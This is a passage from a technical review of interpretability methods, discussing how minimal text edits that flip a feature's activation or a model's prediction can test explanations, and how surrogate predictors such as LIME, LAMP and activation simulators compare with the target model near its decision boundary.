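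Dasgupta and colleagues offer a less demanding alternative, which is to estimate how often the claim holds:

$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu,\; x' \in C_x}\big(f(x') = f(x)\big)$$

For a boundary pair, C_x is the set of all texts closer to x than the reported flip. The formula gives the probability that a text drawn from this set gets the same prediction as x. A result of 0.98 would mean that 2% of the texts drawn also flip the prediction. This probability depends on μ, the way the texts are drawn. Substituting random words mostly produces nonsense, while using words suggested by a language model produces fluent sentences, and a feature may well respond differently to the two.

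### Valid flips that look adversarial

Even the smallest possible edit that flips a prediction may exploit a quirk of the predictor. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into an image it would label a 7. The first method, which looked for the closest flip, produced an image almost identical to the original 9. The second produced something that looked like an adversarial example, and the third produced a much more convincing 7. The classifier was very confident about all three, so checking that the prediction flipped isn't enough to distinguish the convincing 7 from the other two images.

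Altmeyer and colleagues therefore also ask whether an edit is plausible, meaning that the result could be a real example of the new class, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it fits what the model has learned about that class. An edit can have one property without the other. The convincing 7 came from a method that uses a second model, trained to produce realistic digits, so its realism may reflect what that model learned and not what the classifier learned. Text editors based on language models raise the same problem, because their edits usually read naturally whatever the predictor responds to.

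In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) measured how often flips depend on a quirk of the classifier. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket where the classifier gives the new answer but there is no such example. On small datasets, including house prices and criminal records, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. Unjustified counterfactuals were still a minority of those nearby, making up between 0.05% and 27% on average.

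These figures don't carry over directly to text, which has no continuous paths. A similar test for text could use a chain of one-word edits, with a researcher starting from the edited text and trying to reach a naturally occurring one without changing the prediction at any step. The test would probably be most useful for edits that switch a feature on. Most texts don't activate any given feature, so an edit that switches it off would pass too easily.

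### What a feature responds to and what it does

Activation flips show which texts make a feature fire, but not how the feature affects the model's output. Editing the text doesn't isolate the feature's effect, because the same edit changes many other features, any of which could affect the output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, illustrate the gap between how strongly a feature is associated with an answer and how much it affects that answer. In their example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers. Setting the top feature to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but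 they also found a large gap in a wider test on four combinations of model and autoencoder.

The predictions in that test were about whether switching off a feature would make the correct answer more or less likely. Predictions based on gradients were right 91–97% of the time, while those based on a statistical fit between activations and outputs were right only 17–35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is possibly because the fit used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that fire earlier in the text.

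Guo and colleagues also prove that activations and outputs alone can't settle the question in general. This data shows how the model behaves only in the internal states that the observed texts produce, and switching off a feature can put the model in a state that none of those texts produces. Two models could behave identically on every observed text and still react differently to that state.

A feature that fires on a concept may be poor at making a model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) studied steering, which means strengthening a feature to change what the model writes. It looked at the words that each feature's decoder direction promotes, and found that features that led the model to write those words worked much better for steering than features that fired on them.

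Liu and Deng compared the words that best match each feature's encoder with the words its decoder promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the early layers matched a coherent group of input words, but almost none promoted a coherent group of output words. In the last layer, more than half did. Boundary pairs are therefore likely to miss more about late features than about early ones.

The obvious next step, intervening inside the model, can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment in which an intervention changed a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Conversely, switching off a feature that the model does use may have little effect because other features compensate, as Jing and colleagues suspected in LinguaLens.

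### Tests that make a flip more informative

Recording activations as numbers reveals some of these problems without extra work. A fall from 6.0 to 0.2 is much better evidence than a fall from 1.05 to 0.95, even if both cross a cutoff of 1.0. With a JumpReLU autoencoder, the researcher should also record the value before the threshold is applied, because afterward a near miss and a complete absence both appear as zero.

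A control edit shows whether the feature would have reacted to any change of the same kind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes such controls in 32,000 prompts about grammar. In a sentence that begins "The author near the senators", making "author" plural changes the verb that should follow, while making "senators" singular doesn't. Both edits change the number of one noun. If a feature represents whether the subject is singular or plural, it should react to the first edit but not the second. The researchers kept only prompts with the same token length and corresponding words in the same positions, so length and word order can't explain a difference. They also used different sentence templates and words for choosing features and for testing them, which LinguaLens did not do with its pairs.

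Edits that should leave the feature on are as useful as edits that should switch it off. As Lamsiyah and colleagues emphasise, which edits should leave it on depends on what the feature is claimed to detect. A feature for a grammatical property should respond to that property whatever words the sentence contains, but a feature for a particular word need not stay on when that word is removed. In the parcel example, the apology without the word "sorry" was an edit that should have left the feature on.

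The edit should also flip the prediction in more than one context. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding text around a prompt or changing its format altered the set of active features more than substituting words or adding stray punctuation did. A one-word edit that flips the prediction for an isolated sentence may therefore fail to flip it when the sentence is part of an email. If the prediction comes from an answer that the model samples at random, each text also needs several runs, because the answer can change without any edit.

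A more expensive test is whether the flip survives retraining. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, applied it to image classifiers. They trained a second classifier to imitate the first, starting from different random weights, and calculated a non-adversarial rate:

$$NA = \frac{\text{number of edits that flip both classifiers}}{\text{number of edits that flip the first classifier}}$$

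If 200 edits flip one classifier's prediction and 150 of them also flip the prediction of a second, separately trained classifier, the transfer rate is 75%. Bender and colleagues compared six editing methods on a classifier that decides whether a person in a photo has blond hair, and found transfer rates from 19.9% to 96.5%. When the rate is low, most of the flips probably depend on random details of the first classifier's training run.

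A high rate is less conclusive, because two classifiers trained on similar data can share a weakness. The method that scored 96.5% often painted masks and textures on faces instead of changing hair colour realistically. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't detect a meaningless edit that fools both classifiers.

Applying this test to autoencoder features is harder, since retraining produces a new set of features that someone has to match to the old ones. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched features have similar decoder directions separately from how many have the same effect on the output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share that passed the output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Whether a feature that passes also keeps its meaning is an open question, and running the original minimal pair on the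 matched feature would be one way to find out. If the flip doesn't carry over, the result still holds for the original feature, but there is less reason to think that the feature captures something general.

### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose a researcher tests a description on 30 random pairs and the feature behaves as predicted on all of them. This sounds convincing, but it is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If the description fails on a share p of all pairs, the probability of seeing no failures in 30 is (1 − p)³⁰. For a failure rate of 9.5%, this is:

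$$(1 - 0.095)^{30} \approx 0.05$$

A description that fails almost one time in ten would still pass the test 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the researcher can therefore rule out failure rates above about 10%, but not lower ones. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 pairs without a failure.

Even this modest conclusion requires random pairs, which a boundary search doesn't produce. The search tries edits until one flips the prediction and discards the rest, so 30 reported flips could come from 30 attempts or from 10,000. It also tends to start from texts that activate the feature strongly, and its editor uses some words more often than others.

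The results also depend on which texts the researcher samples from. Dasgupta and colleagues split census records into two groups with different proportions of high earners and compared four explanation methods on each. The most consistent method differed between the groups. A failure rate therefore means little unless the researcher says which collection of texts it applies to.

Because each boundary pair is unique, it is also hard to test whether such pairs are reliable explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if no explanation ever occurs twice, no finite random sample can show whether the explanations are reliable. In one of their experiments, a method gave every word of a film review as its explanation. These explanations were perfectly consistent by definition, but their estimated consistency was zero because no two reviews had the same explanation.

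A researcher can get around this by turning the pair into a general rule, such as "removing an apology switches this feature off". The researcher decides in advance how to make the edits, then applies them to texts drawn at random from a stated collection and counts every failure. Searching is still better for finding rare exceptions. If a rule fails once in every thousand pairs, a random sample of 30 pairs will contain no failures 97% of the time.

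## The case for searching with a surrogate predictor

Most of the searches described so far run every edited text through the target model, which can take thousands of runs. The alternative is to run the target model on a sample of texts, fit a surrogate predictor to its outputs, and search with the surrogate.

A surrogate predictor saves the most computation when the target is slow to run. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for prompt edits that make an image generator produce a picture that doesn't match the prompt. To test one prompt, they generate three images and have another large model grade each one. Searching over thousands of prompts this way would take a lot of computation.

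For other targets, a company may let people see the model's answers but not its internal calculations, which rules out editors such as MiCE that need gradients. The answers can also vary between runs on the same text. If a model answers "yes" to a text 60% of the time, it typically takes about 100 runs to estimate this rate to within 5 percentage points. A linear surrogate fitted to single answers on many similar texts averages out much of this noise, and always gives the same answer to the same text.

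A simple surrogate is also easier to understand. For example, Neuron to Graph produces token graphs that act as surrogates for neurons and that people can read. If a surrogate is linear, the smallest change that flips its prediction is easy to find.

These arguments are stronger for a model's behaviour than for its features. One run of an open model gives the activations of every feature in a layer, so a surrogate for one feature may save little computation. With a closed model, outsiders can't record the activations they would need to fit a surrogate.

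*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to build a surrogate. A researcher generates inputs, records the target's answers, optionally gives more weight to inputs close to the one of interest, and fits a simple model to the results. The researcher has to balance simplicity, fidelity (how often the surrogate agrees with the target) and coverage (how wide a range of inputs the surrogate applies to). A straight line can follow a short stretch of a winding boundary but not all of it, so a surrogate that covers less can be both simple and accurate.

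### LIME: a linear fit around one text

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), applies this recipe to a single text. It deletes random sets of words, records the target's probability for each shortened text, and fits a linear model that adds up a weight for every word still present. The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

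Here x is the original text, z is a shortened version, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words remain. The target's output is f(z) and the surrogate's is g(z′). D is the distance between the two texts, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. With σ at 0.5, a text at distance 0.25 has a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.02. LIME also limits how many words can have a nonzero weight in the surrogate, so that a person can read the result.

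In the parcel example, suppose LIME produced this surrogate for the feature's score:

$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 5.7 \times \text{sorry} + 0.2 \times \text{late}$$

Each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The original text scores 6.0, deleting "late" gives 5.8, and deleting "sorry" gives 0.3, which is below the cutoff of 1.0. You can read the smallest deletion that flips the prediction from the weights, without a search. But the surrogate has no weight for words that weren't in the original text, so it can't distinguish replacing "sorry" with "glad" from replacing it with "apologetic".

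Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on book and DVD reviews. They used classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. They also tested a direct search that deleted the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction flipped. This search did much worse than LIME on decision trees, because deleting one word at a time often had no effect. LIME avoids this problem by deleting words in random groups.

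A surrogate can identify the right words and still fail to flip when the target does. Another experiment in the LIME paper came closer to testing this by marking a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and checking whether removing them changed the classifier's prediction. LIME's surrogates predicted the result better than three other methods did, for every classifier tested. But removing a quarter of the vocabulary is a much larger edit than a boundary search usually makes.

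Reading the weights can also expose a surface cue. A classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME showed that the prediction depended on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new set of websites about the two subjects, a classifier of this kind was only 57.3% accurate.

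The surrogate's weights depend on the size of the region it covers. In a toy example with two variables, Poyiadzi and colleagues found that one variable's weight was positive for a large region and negative for a smaller one. A single LIME fit could therefore give the wrong direction for a small edit. Repeating the fit with several values of σ would show whether the direction is stable.

### LAMP: a linear fit to a model's stated reasons

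Individual words are a poor way to describe some decisions. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, instead build a surrogate from factors that the target model names itself, such as the tone of a film review. The method needs only the model's written answers:

1. The model classifies a text, gives a probability, and lists the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. After ten repetitions, the model condenses the resulting 50 factors into five.
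2. The program changes the weights slightly at random, shows them to the model with the same text, and asks for a new probability. It repeats this many times.
3. The program fits a linear model that predicts the probability from the five weights.

The size of the random changes matters. If they are too large, the relationship may no longer be close to linear, and if they are too small, noise hides it. Chen and colleagues approximate the total error for changes of up to δ as:

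$$MSE(\delta) = \frac{1}{36}\lVert H\rVert_F^2\,\delta^4 + \frac{s^2}{n\,\delta^d}$$

H measures how sharply the surface curves, s² is the amount of noise, n is the number of samples and d is the number of factors. As δ grows, the error from curvature increases and the error from noise decreases. The program estimates the best δ and discards samples outside it. With five factors, doubling the curvature makes the best δ about 14% smaller.

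Chen and colleagues tested LAMP on four language models and three tasks: judging film reviews, recognising controversial prompts and recognising hateful comments. The surrogates explained between 16% and 42% of the variation in the probabilities they were fitted to. The fit was worst when the model was almost certain, because changing the weights barely moved its answer. The fit was better at intermediate probabilities, which is encouraging for a boundary search.

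All of this data came from changing the weights without changing the text. To test the surrogates on edited texts, the researchers had a language model rewrite each text to emphasise some factors more and others less. The target then produced a probability and new weights for the rewritten text, and the surrogate predicted the probability from those weights. The average squared error ranged from 0.004 to 0.076, or typical errors of about 7 to 28 percentage points. An error of 28 points could easily put a text on the wrong side of the boundary.

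LIME did much worse in the same test, with errors from 0.13 to 0.72. The highest of these are above 0.25, the largest error possible from always predicting a probability of 0.5. But the comparison is unfair to LIME, because the researchers' version used only 50 shortened texts, far too few to estimate a weight for every word in a long review. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000.

More fundamentally, LAMP needs the target to supply the factor weights for every new text, so it doesn't save any runs of the target when a search edits the text. It also models the probability that the target states in words, which may differ from how often the target would give each answer. LAMP is more useful for understanding a model's stated reasons than for replacing the model in a search.

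### Simulating activations from a description

For learned features, the best-known surrogate is a language model with a written description of the feature. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from texts that activated it. Then, using only the description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations:

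$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2\;\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated values give about 0.

OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Descriptions are usually tested on a mix of random texts and the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues explain that this mix is biased towards strong activations but gives stable scores without hundreds of texts per feature.

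Neither kind of text resembles the slightly edited ones in a boundary search. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description could do very badly on unfamiliar texts, because it only describes a correlation. The score also doesn't measure scale. If every simulated activation is half the real one, the correlation is still 1, but with a cutoff of 1.0 the simulator gives the wrong answer whenever the real activation is between 1 and 2.

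EleutherAI tested simulation on SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B predicted, from a feature's description and a 32-token passage, whether the feature was active on the last token. It correctly classified 42% of the active features and about 90% of the inactive ones. Since only about 50 of the SAE's 131,000 features are active at a time, a 10% error rate on the rest means about 13,000 false positives. Among active features, the correlation between predicted and real strength was at most 0.21.

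A search on a single feature avoids the problem of 13,000 false alarms at once, but missing most of the real activations is a serious problem. If the simulator predicts "inactive" for the original text, the search starts on the wrong side of the boundary. Starting from texts that activate the feature strongly would help, because the simulator detected strong activations more often. A larger simulator helped very little, as Llama 3.1 70B detected only 44% of active features. Giving the smaller model each description's fuzzing score helped much more, raising the share to 58%.

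Training the simulator is another option. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains one on existing SAE descriptions and web texts, then searches for the description whose simulated activations correlate best with the feature's real activations.

A simulator predicts a feature's activation from a description that a person can read, so an edit that flips the prediction but not the activation shows where the description needs correcting. Simulation rarely saves computation, though, because GPT-4 is far larger than GPT-2, and running GPT-2 directly takes much less than simulating it.

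### Atomic Concept Edits: rules learned from prompt edits

Kalibhat and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a surrogate specifically to predict the effects of edits. Their method, Atomic Concept Edits, uses a language model to break a prompt into concepts and add, remove or replace one at a time. For "A sheep in a grassy field", it might replace the sheep with a goat or remove the field. The method also changes any words that depend on the edited concept. For example, replacing "man" with "woman" in a prompt about a man and his son also changes "his" to "her".

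The target model then responds to each edited prompt, and an automatic grader checks whether the response meets a goal, such as giving the wrong answer to a mathematics problem. This produces a list of prompts, edits and outcomes. A language model uses some of these examples to write general rules about which kinds of edits succeed and which fail. One rule for GPT-5 is to add a variable that isn't needed to solve the problem.

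The surrogate is a language model that reads the rules and predicts whether a new edit will succeed. The program shows the surrogate's mistakes to another copy of the model, which proposes several revised sets of rules. The program keeps the set that predicts best on separate validation examples, then repeats the process. The table shows accuracy on examples that were not used to write or choose the rules. TextGrad is an existing method that improves prompts using written feedback.

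| Goal of the edits | Target model | Edits collected | Accuracy, initial rules | Accuracy, final rules | Accuracy, TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An image that doesn't match the prompt | Imagen 4 | About 1,200 | 82.14% | 92.08% | 76.67% |
| An answer of fewer than 50 words | GPT-4o | About 2,500 | 93.29% | 95.81% | 89.97% |
| A wrong answer to a mathematics problem | GPT-5 | About 400 | 68.76% | 76.20% | 66.66% |

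The researchers balanced successes and failures, so guessing would score about 50%. The surrogate was still wrong about nearly one in four edits to mathematics problems, for which it had the fewest examples.

These accuracies are more relevant to a boundary search than ordinary accuracy is, because every test example is an edit. A surrogate could agree with the target on 95% of ordinary texts because most of them are easy to classify, and still fail to predict the effect of changing one word. The program stopped editing a prompt once it met the goal, so a success usually means that the edit flipped the outcome. Each edit changes one concept, though it may change more words than necessary.

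The rules also helped find flips in the target itself. The researchers generated sequences of up to four edits, with and without the rules, and tested them on the target models. With the rules, the share of prompts that reached the goal rose from 13% to 62% for GPT-5 on mathematics, from 30% to 49% for GPT-4o on short answers, and from 84% to 97% for Imagen 4. This is good evidence that a surrogate can suggest useful edits even when many of its predictions are wrong, provided someone checks the edits on the target.

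However, on mathematics problems, the edited prompts for GPT-5 shared more wording with each other when the program used the rules. A search that relies on known strategies may be less likely to find a new kind of flip.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A language model simulating a predictor might answer from its general knowledge and make little use of the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from tests on six text datasets, including film reviews, news articles and short biographies.

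In one experiment, four language models had to predict the answers of text classifiers. Some prompts contained only the task and the names of the classes. Others added 20 example texts with the classifier's answers, an explanation of the classifier, or both. The explanations were lists of concepts, LIME weights for individual words, or written reasons. Each model then predicted the classifier's answers on 20 new texts.

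The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right about half of them and wrong about the other half. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore agree with the classifier only 50% of the time. To do better, a simulator had to predict some of the classifier's mistakes.

Lists of concepts raised three of the four simulators' agreement with the classifier by only about one to three percentage points. Word weights and written reasons helped them less or not at all. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with explanations. The simulators mostly gave the same answers whatever information the prompts included, with 77% to 90% agreement between any two types of prompt.

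The clearest case was film reviews, where the simulators agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. When the prompt contained only the class names, or the class names and a general list of concepts, they agreed with the correct labels more than 90% of the time. They were labelling the reviews on their own instead of simulating the classifier. Explicitly telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when its own label would differ, generally made the predictions worse.

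The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to how often the simulator agreed with the classifier. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation associated dentists with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave only academic words, such as "Professor" and "Faculty", as evidence against someone being a dentist. The simulator's average agreement with the classifier was 71.2% with either explanation.

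Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" keeps the simulator from solving the task without the examples and explanations, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that gave only this information, and it outperformed every real concept-based explanation.

The researchers say their results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. All the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models might follow explanations more closely. Explanations also helped more on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge was less reliable.

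The problem is different for a learned feature, which has no correct label for the simulator to fall back on. The simulator has to use the description, at least to know the topic, but it could still replace an unusual condition with the ordinary meaning of the words. Suppose a description reads "fires on the word 'sorry', including when nobody is apologising, but not on other apologies". If the simulator treats this as "fires on apologies", a search will find the boundary of what the simulator considers an apology. Parkhamchuk and Payne's results fit this concern, since the experts' more precise descriptions scored badly when a language model had to apply them.

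Atomic Concept Edits could have the same weakness. A language model hardly needs rules to predict that asking for a one-sentence answer will shorten the answer. For three of the seven models that Kalibhat and colleagues tested on this task, improving the rules didn't change the surrogate's accuracy. The improvements of about 10 points for Imagen 4 and 7 points for GPT-5 are better evidence that the rules matter. Testing the surrogate without any rules would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from general knowledge.

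The same control would work for a boundary search. A researcher could repeat the search with the description removed, and again with the description of a related feature. If the same edits still flip the simulator's prediction, they reveal more about the simulator than about the feature. LIME doesn't need this control, because its linear model has no built-in information about language and is fitted entirely to the target's outputs.

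## Where a surrogate's boundary differs from the model's

A surrogate usually comes with a fidelity figure, such as 96% agreement with the target model, but an edit that flips the surrogate may flip the target less often than that. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models Through Counterfactuals*, point out that even a surrogate that agrees with the target 99% of the time can mislead on the remaining 1% of cases. A boundary search makes this problem worse because it chooses texts close to the surrogate's boundary, where disagreement is most likely.

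### Why average agreement isn't enough

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 texts through a feature and its surrogate, and the two agree on 96% of them. If 300 of the 400 disagreements fall among the 500 texts nearest the boundary, the two agree on only 40% of those texts and on 98.9% of the other 9,500.

A surrogate's agreement with the model on a yes-or-no question can be as low as 40%, even though tossing a coin would give about 50%, because the surrogate's errors aren't random. If its boundary is slightly out of place, it gives the wrong answer for every text between its own boundary and the model's, and all of those texts are close to the model's boundary.

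In a second invented example, the real feature fires when a text's score is above 1.0, but the surrogate predicts that it fires only above 1.2.

| Search | Score where it stops | Surrogate's answer | Real feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down from 2.0 | 1.15 | Off | On | The feature hasn't flipped |
| Up from 0.5 | 1.25 | On | On | The feature has flipped, but a smaller change would have been enough |

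With a surrogate cutoff of 0.8, the downward search would instead find real flips but make larger edits than necessary, and the upward search would find false flips.

Smaller edits make false flips more common, so a search for the smallest flip tends to end where the surrogate and the feature disagree. The two cutoffs are 0.2 apart. If each edit lowers the score by 0.1, the downward search always stops between them, where the surrogate is wrong. If each edit lowers it by 0.4, the search stops somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2, which is between the cutoffs only about half the time.

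A surrogate's errors cause trouble even when they are spread evenly, because most edits don't flip anything. Suppose a text has 1,000 possible one-word edits and 10 of them switch the feature off. A surrogate that classifies 98% of the edits correctly will find nearly all 10, but it will also predict flips for about 20 of the other 990, so about two thirds of its predicted flips will be false.

### Agreement close to the input

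Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how a surrogate's error changes with distance. The target was a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 places where the network's probability was almost exactly 50%. For each place, Burger fitted a simple model with a straight boundary to the network's outputs at 3,000 random points around it, then tested the model on another 4,500 points around the same place.

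Burger also calculated a skill score, which compares the surrogate with a constant guess:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}$$

D is the average squared difference between two sets of probabilities, f is the target, g is the surrogate, and r always predicts the target's average probability. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than r.

| Distance from the chosen place | Share of test points | Average squared difference | Skill |
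|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The error was about two and a half times as large in the nearest group as in the farthest. So few of the test points were nearby that halving the error in the nearest group would lower the overall error only from 0.054 to 0.051. At the chosen places, the surrogate's probability was off by 19 percentage points on average.

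The size of this effect probably won't carry over to text. The data had only two dimensions, all 50 places were on the boundary, and the fit gave distant points as much weight as near ones, whereas LIME gives near points more. But any average over a wide range of texts will still mostly reflect those far from the boundary if they are the most common.

Two surrogates with the same fidelity can also point to different edits. In another experiment, Burger fitted LIME surrogates to a model of census records, using six properties of each person, such as age and occupation. Drawing a new random sample from the same records left the average error at 0.0064 but changed which property had the largest weight for 8% of the people. Shuffling the values of each property among the sampled records raised the error only to 0.0066 but changed the top property for 20%. The largest weight often determines which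 edit looks smallest, so surrogates that are equally faithful on average could lead a search to quite different pairs.

### Texts unlike the ones used for fitting

An edited text may also be unlike anything in the surrogate's training data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied how closely surrogates match their target models on unfamiliar inputs. They made the surrogates by simplifying the target models themselves, which might seem safer than fitting a separate model to the target's answers.

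The targets were small language models trained on sequences of nested brackets, such as "[ { } ]", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict which bracket closes one opened much earlier. They did this using attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences a prediction. Friedman and colleagues simplified the models by compressing the vectors used to compute attention to as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals. On new arrangements, the originals were still almost always right, but the simplified models often gave different answers. The compressed vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the originals needed.

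Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the original models look more accurate than they were. It let each token draw on only one earlier token, and it matched the originals well on new arrangements. But on sequences nested more deeply than any in the training data, the originals were right about 75% of the time and the simplified models did slightly better.

Simplified versions of models trained to complete Java code showed a similar loss of fidelity. They agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but agreement did not fall on more deeply nested Java. The loss was largest where a prediction depended on a precise detail. For one attention component, agreement on words that repeated an earlier word was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

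In a boundary search, the first type of failure could produce false flips, since the surrogate's prediction changes on an unfamiliar text when the target's doesn't. The second type could make the search miss real flips, since the target makes errors that the surrogate doesn't. But these experiments tested new kinds of sequence rather than small edits, so they don't show how far fidelity falls when someone changes one word.

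*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general argument that a surrogate is only as good as the questions used to test it. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people. A standard analysis found regions that apparently responded to the people's emotions. The paper treats every explanation of a model as a surrogate that answers questions about the model, and defines its error as:

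$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(C),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

Here q is a question about the model C, q(C) is the true answer, and S_e(q) is the answer the explanation e gives. D measures how far apart the two answers are, and μ is the distribution of questions. Measuring fidelity on ordinary web text uses one μ and a boundary search uses another, so a low error under the first doesn't guarantee a low error under the second.

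A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. If "sorry" appears in every apology in a collection of texts and nowhere else, a surrogate that detects the word and one that detects apologies have the same fidelity. More texts from the same collection can't distinguish them, even though their boundaries differ.

The paper also shows that when at least one explanation fits the test perfectly, dropping questions can only increase the number that do. A narrower test therefore can't solve the problem. The test has to include texts on which the candidate explanations differ, which for a boundary search means edited texts.

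### Surrogates that flip too often or too rarely

A surrogate can be accurate on individual texts and still get the overall number of flips wrong. Guan, He and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, which simulates how opinions spread among a billion imaginary people. A flip in this setting is a change of opinion. Using a language model for every conversation would have taken far too much computation, so they trained small surrogates to predict whether the model, playing a person with a given background, would agree, disagree or stay neutral after talking to someone influential.

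Each surrogate received two scores. The first is its average F1 score over the three opinions, which combines precision and recall. The second is the change-rate gap, the difference between how often the surrogate changes an opinion and how often the language model does.

One surrogate learned to predict opinions about whether humans will build a city on Mars within 50 years. Its F1 score was nearly the same after six passes through the training data (0.843) as after nine (0.835), but its change-rate gap was 7.1 percentage points after six passes and 2.5 after nine. In related tests in Chinese and French, the language model changed its opinion on this topic in about 22% of conversations, so a 7-point gap is a substantial error. On a statement about AI and unemployment, five types of surrogate had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.77, but their gaps ranged from 8.6 to 19.4 points.

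This is possible because the gap depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose a surrogate mispredicts 16 out of 100 conversations. If it predicts eight changes that don't happen and misses eight that do, the gap is zero. If it predicts twelve that don't happen and misses four, the gap is 8 points, although the accuracy is the same.

Guan and colleagues recommend shortlisting surrogates by F1 and then choosing the one with the smallest gap. That makes sense for simulating a population, where errors in opposite directions cancel out, but it isn't enough for a boundary search, where each pair has to be right. A large gap is a clear warning, but a surrogate with no gap could still be wrong about most of its flips.

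### How often flips carry over to another model

The most useful figure would be the percentage of edits flipping the surrogate's prediction that also flip the target model's. Some studies come close to measuring this by finding edits that flip one text classifier's prediction and testing them on another classifier.

In the iFlip study, Wang and colleagues had language models write edits to flip a BERT classifier's predictions, then tested the same edits on a RoBERTa classifier for the same task. They also searched for edits directly on RoBERTa. The table shows the flip rates with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and the classifier's confidence as feedback.

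| Task | Search on BERT, test on BERT | Search on BERT, test on RoBERTa | Search and test on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| News topics | 89.0% | 80.4% | 88.0% |
| Sentence pairs, editing the first | 58.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% |
| Sentence pairs, editing the second | 64.2% | 67.8% | 83.0% |

The loss from searching on the wrong classifier was about 15 percentage points in the last row, but only about one point in the row above. The result also depends on the editor. With the smaller OLMo 2 7B, the flip rate for edits to the first sentence fell from 66% on BERT to 44% on RoBERTa.

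These rates include edits that failed to flip BERT, so they give only a range for the share of BERT's flips that carried over to RoBERTa. For film reviews the range is narrow, 94% to 95%, because nearly every edit flipped BERT. The share could be anywhere from 78% to 90% for news articles, and from 40% to 100% for edits to the first sentence of a pair, depending on how many of the edits that failed on BERT worked on RoBERTa.

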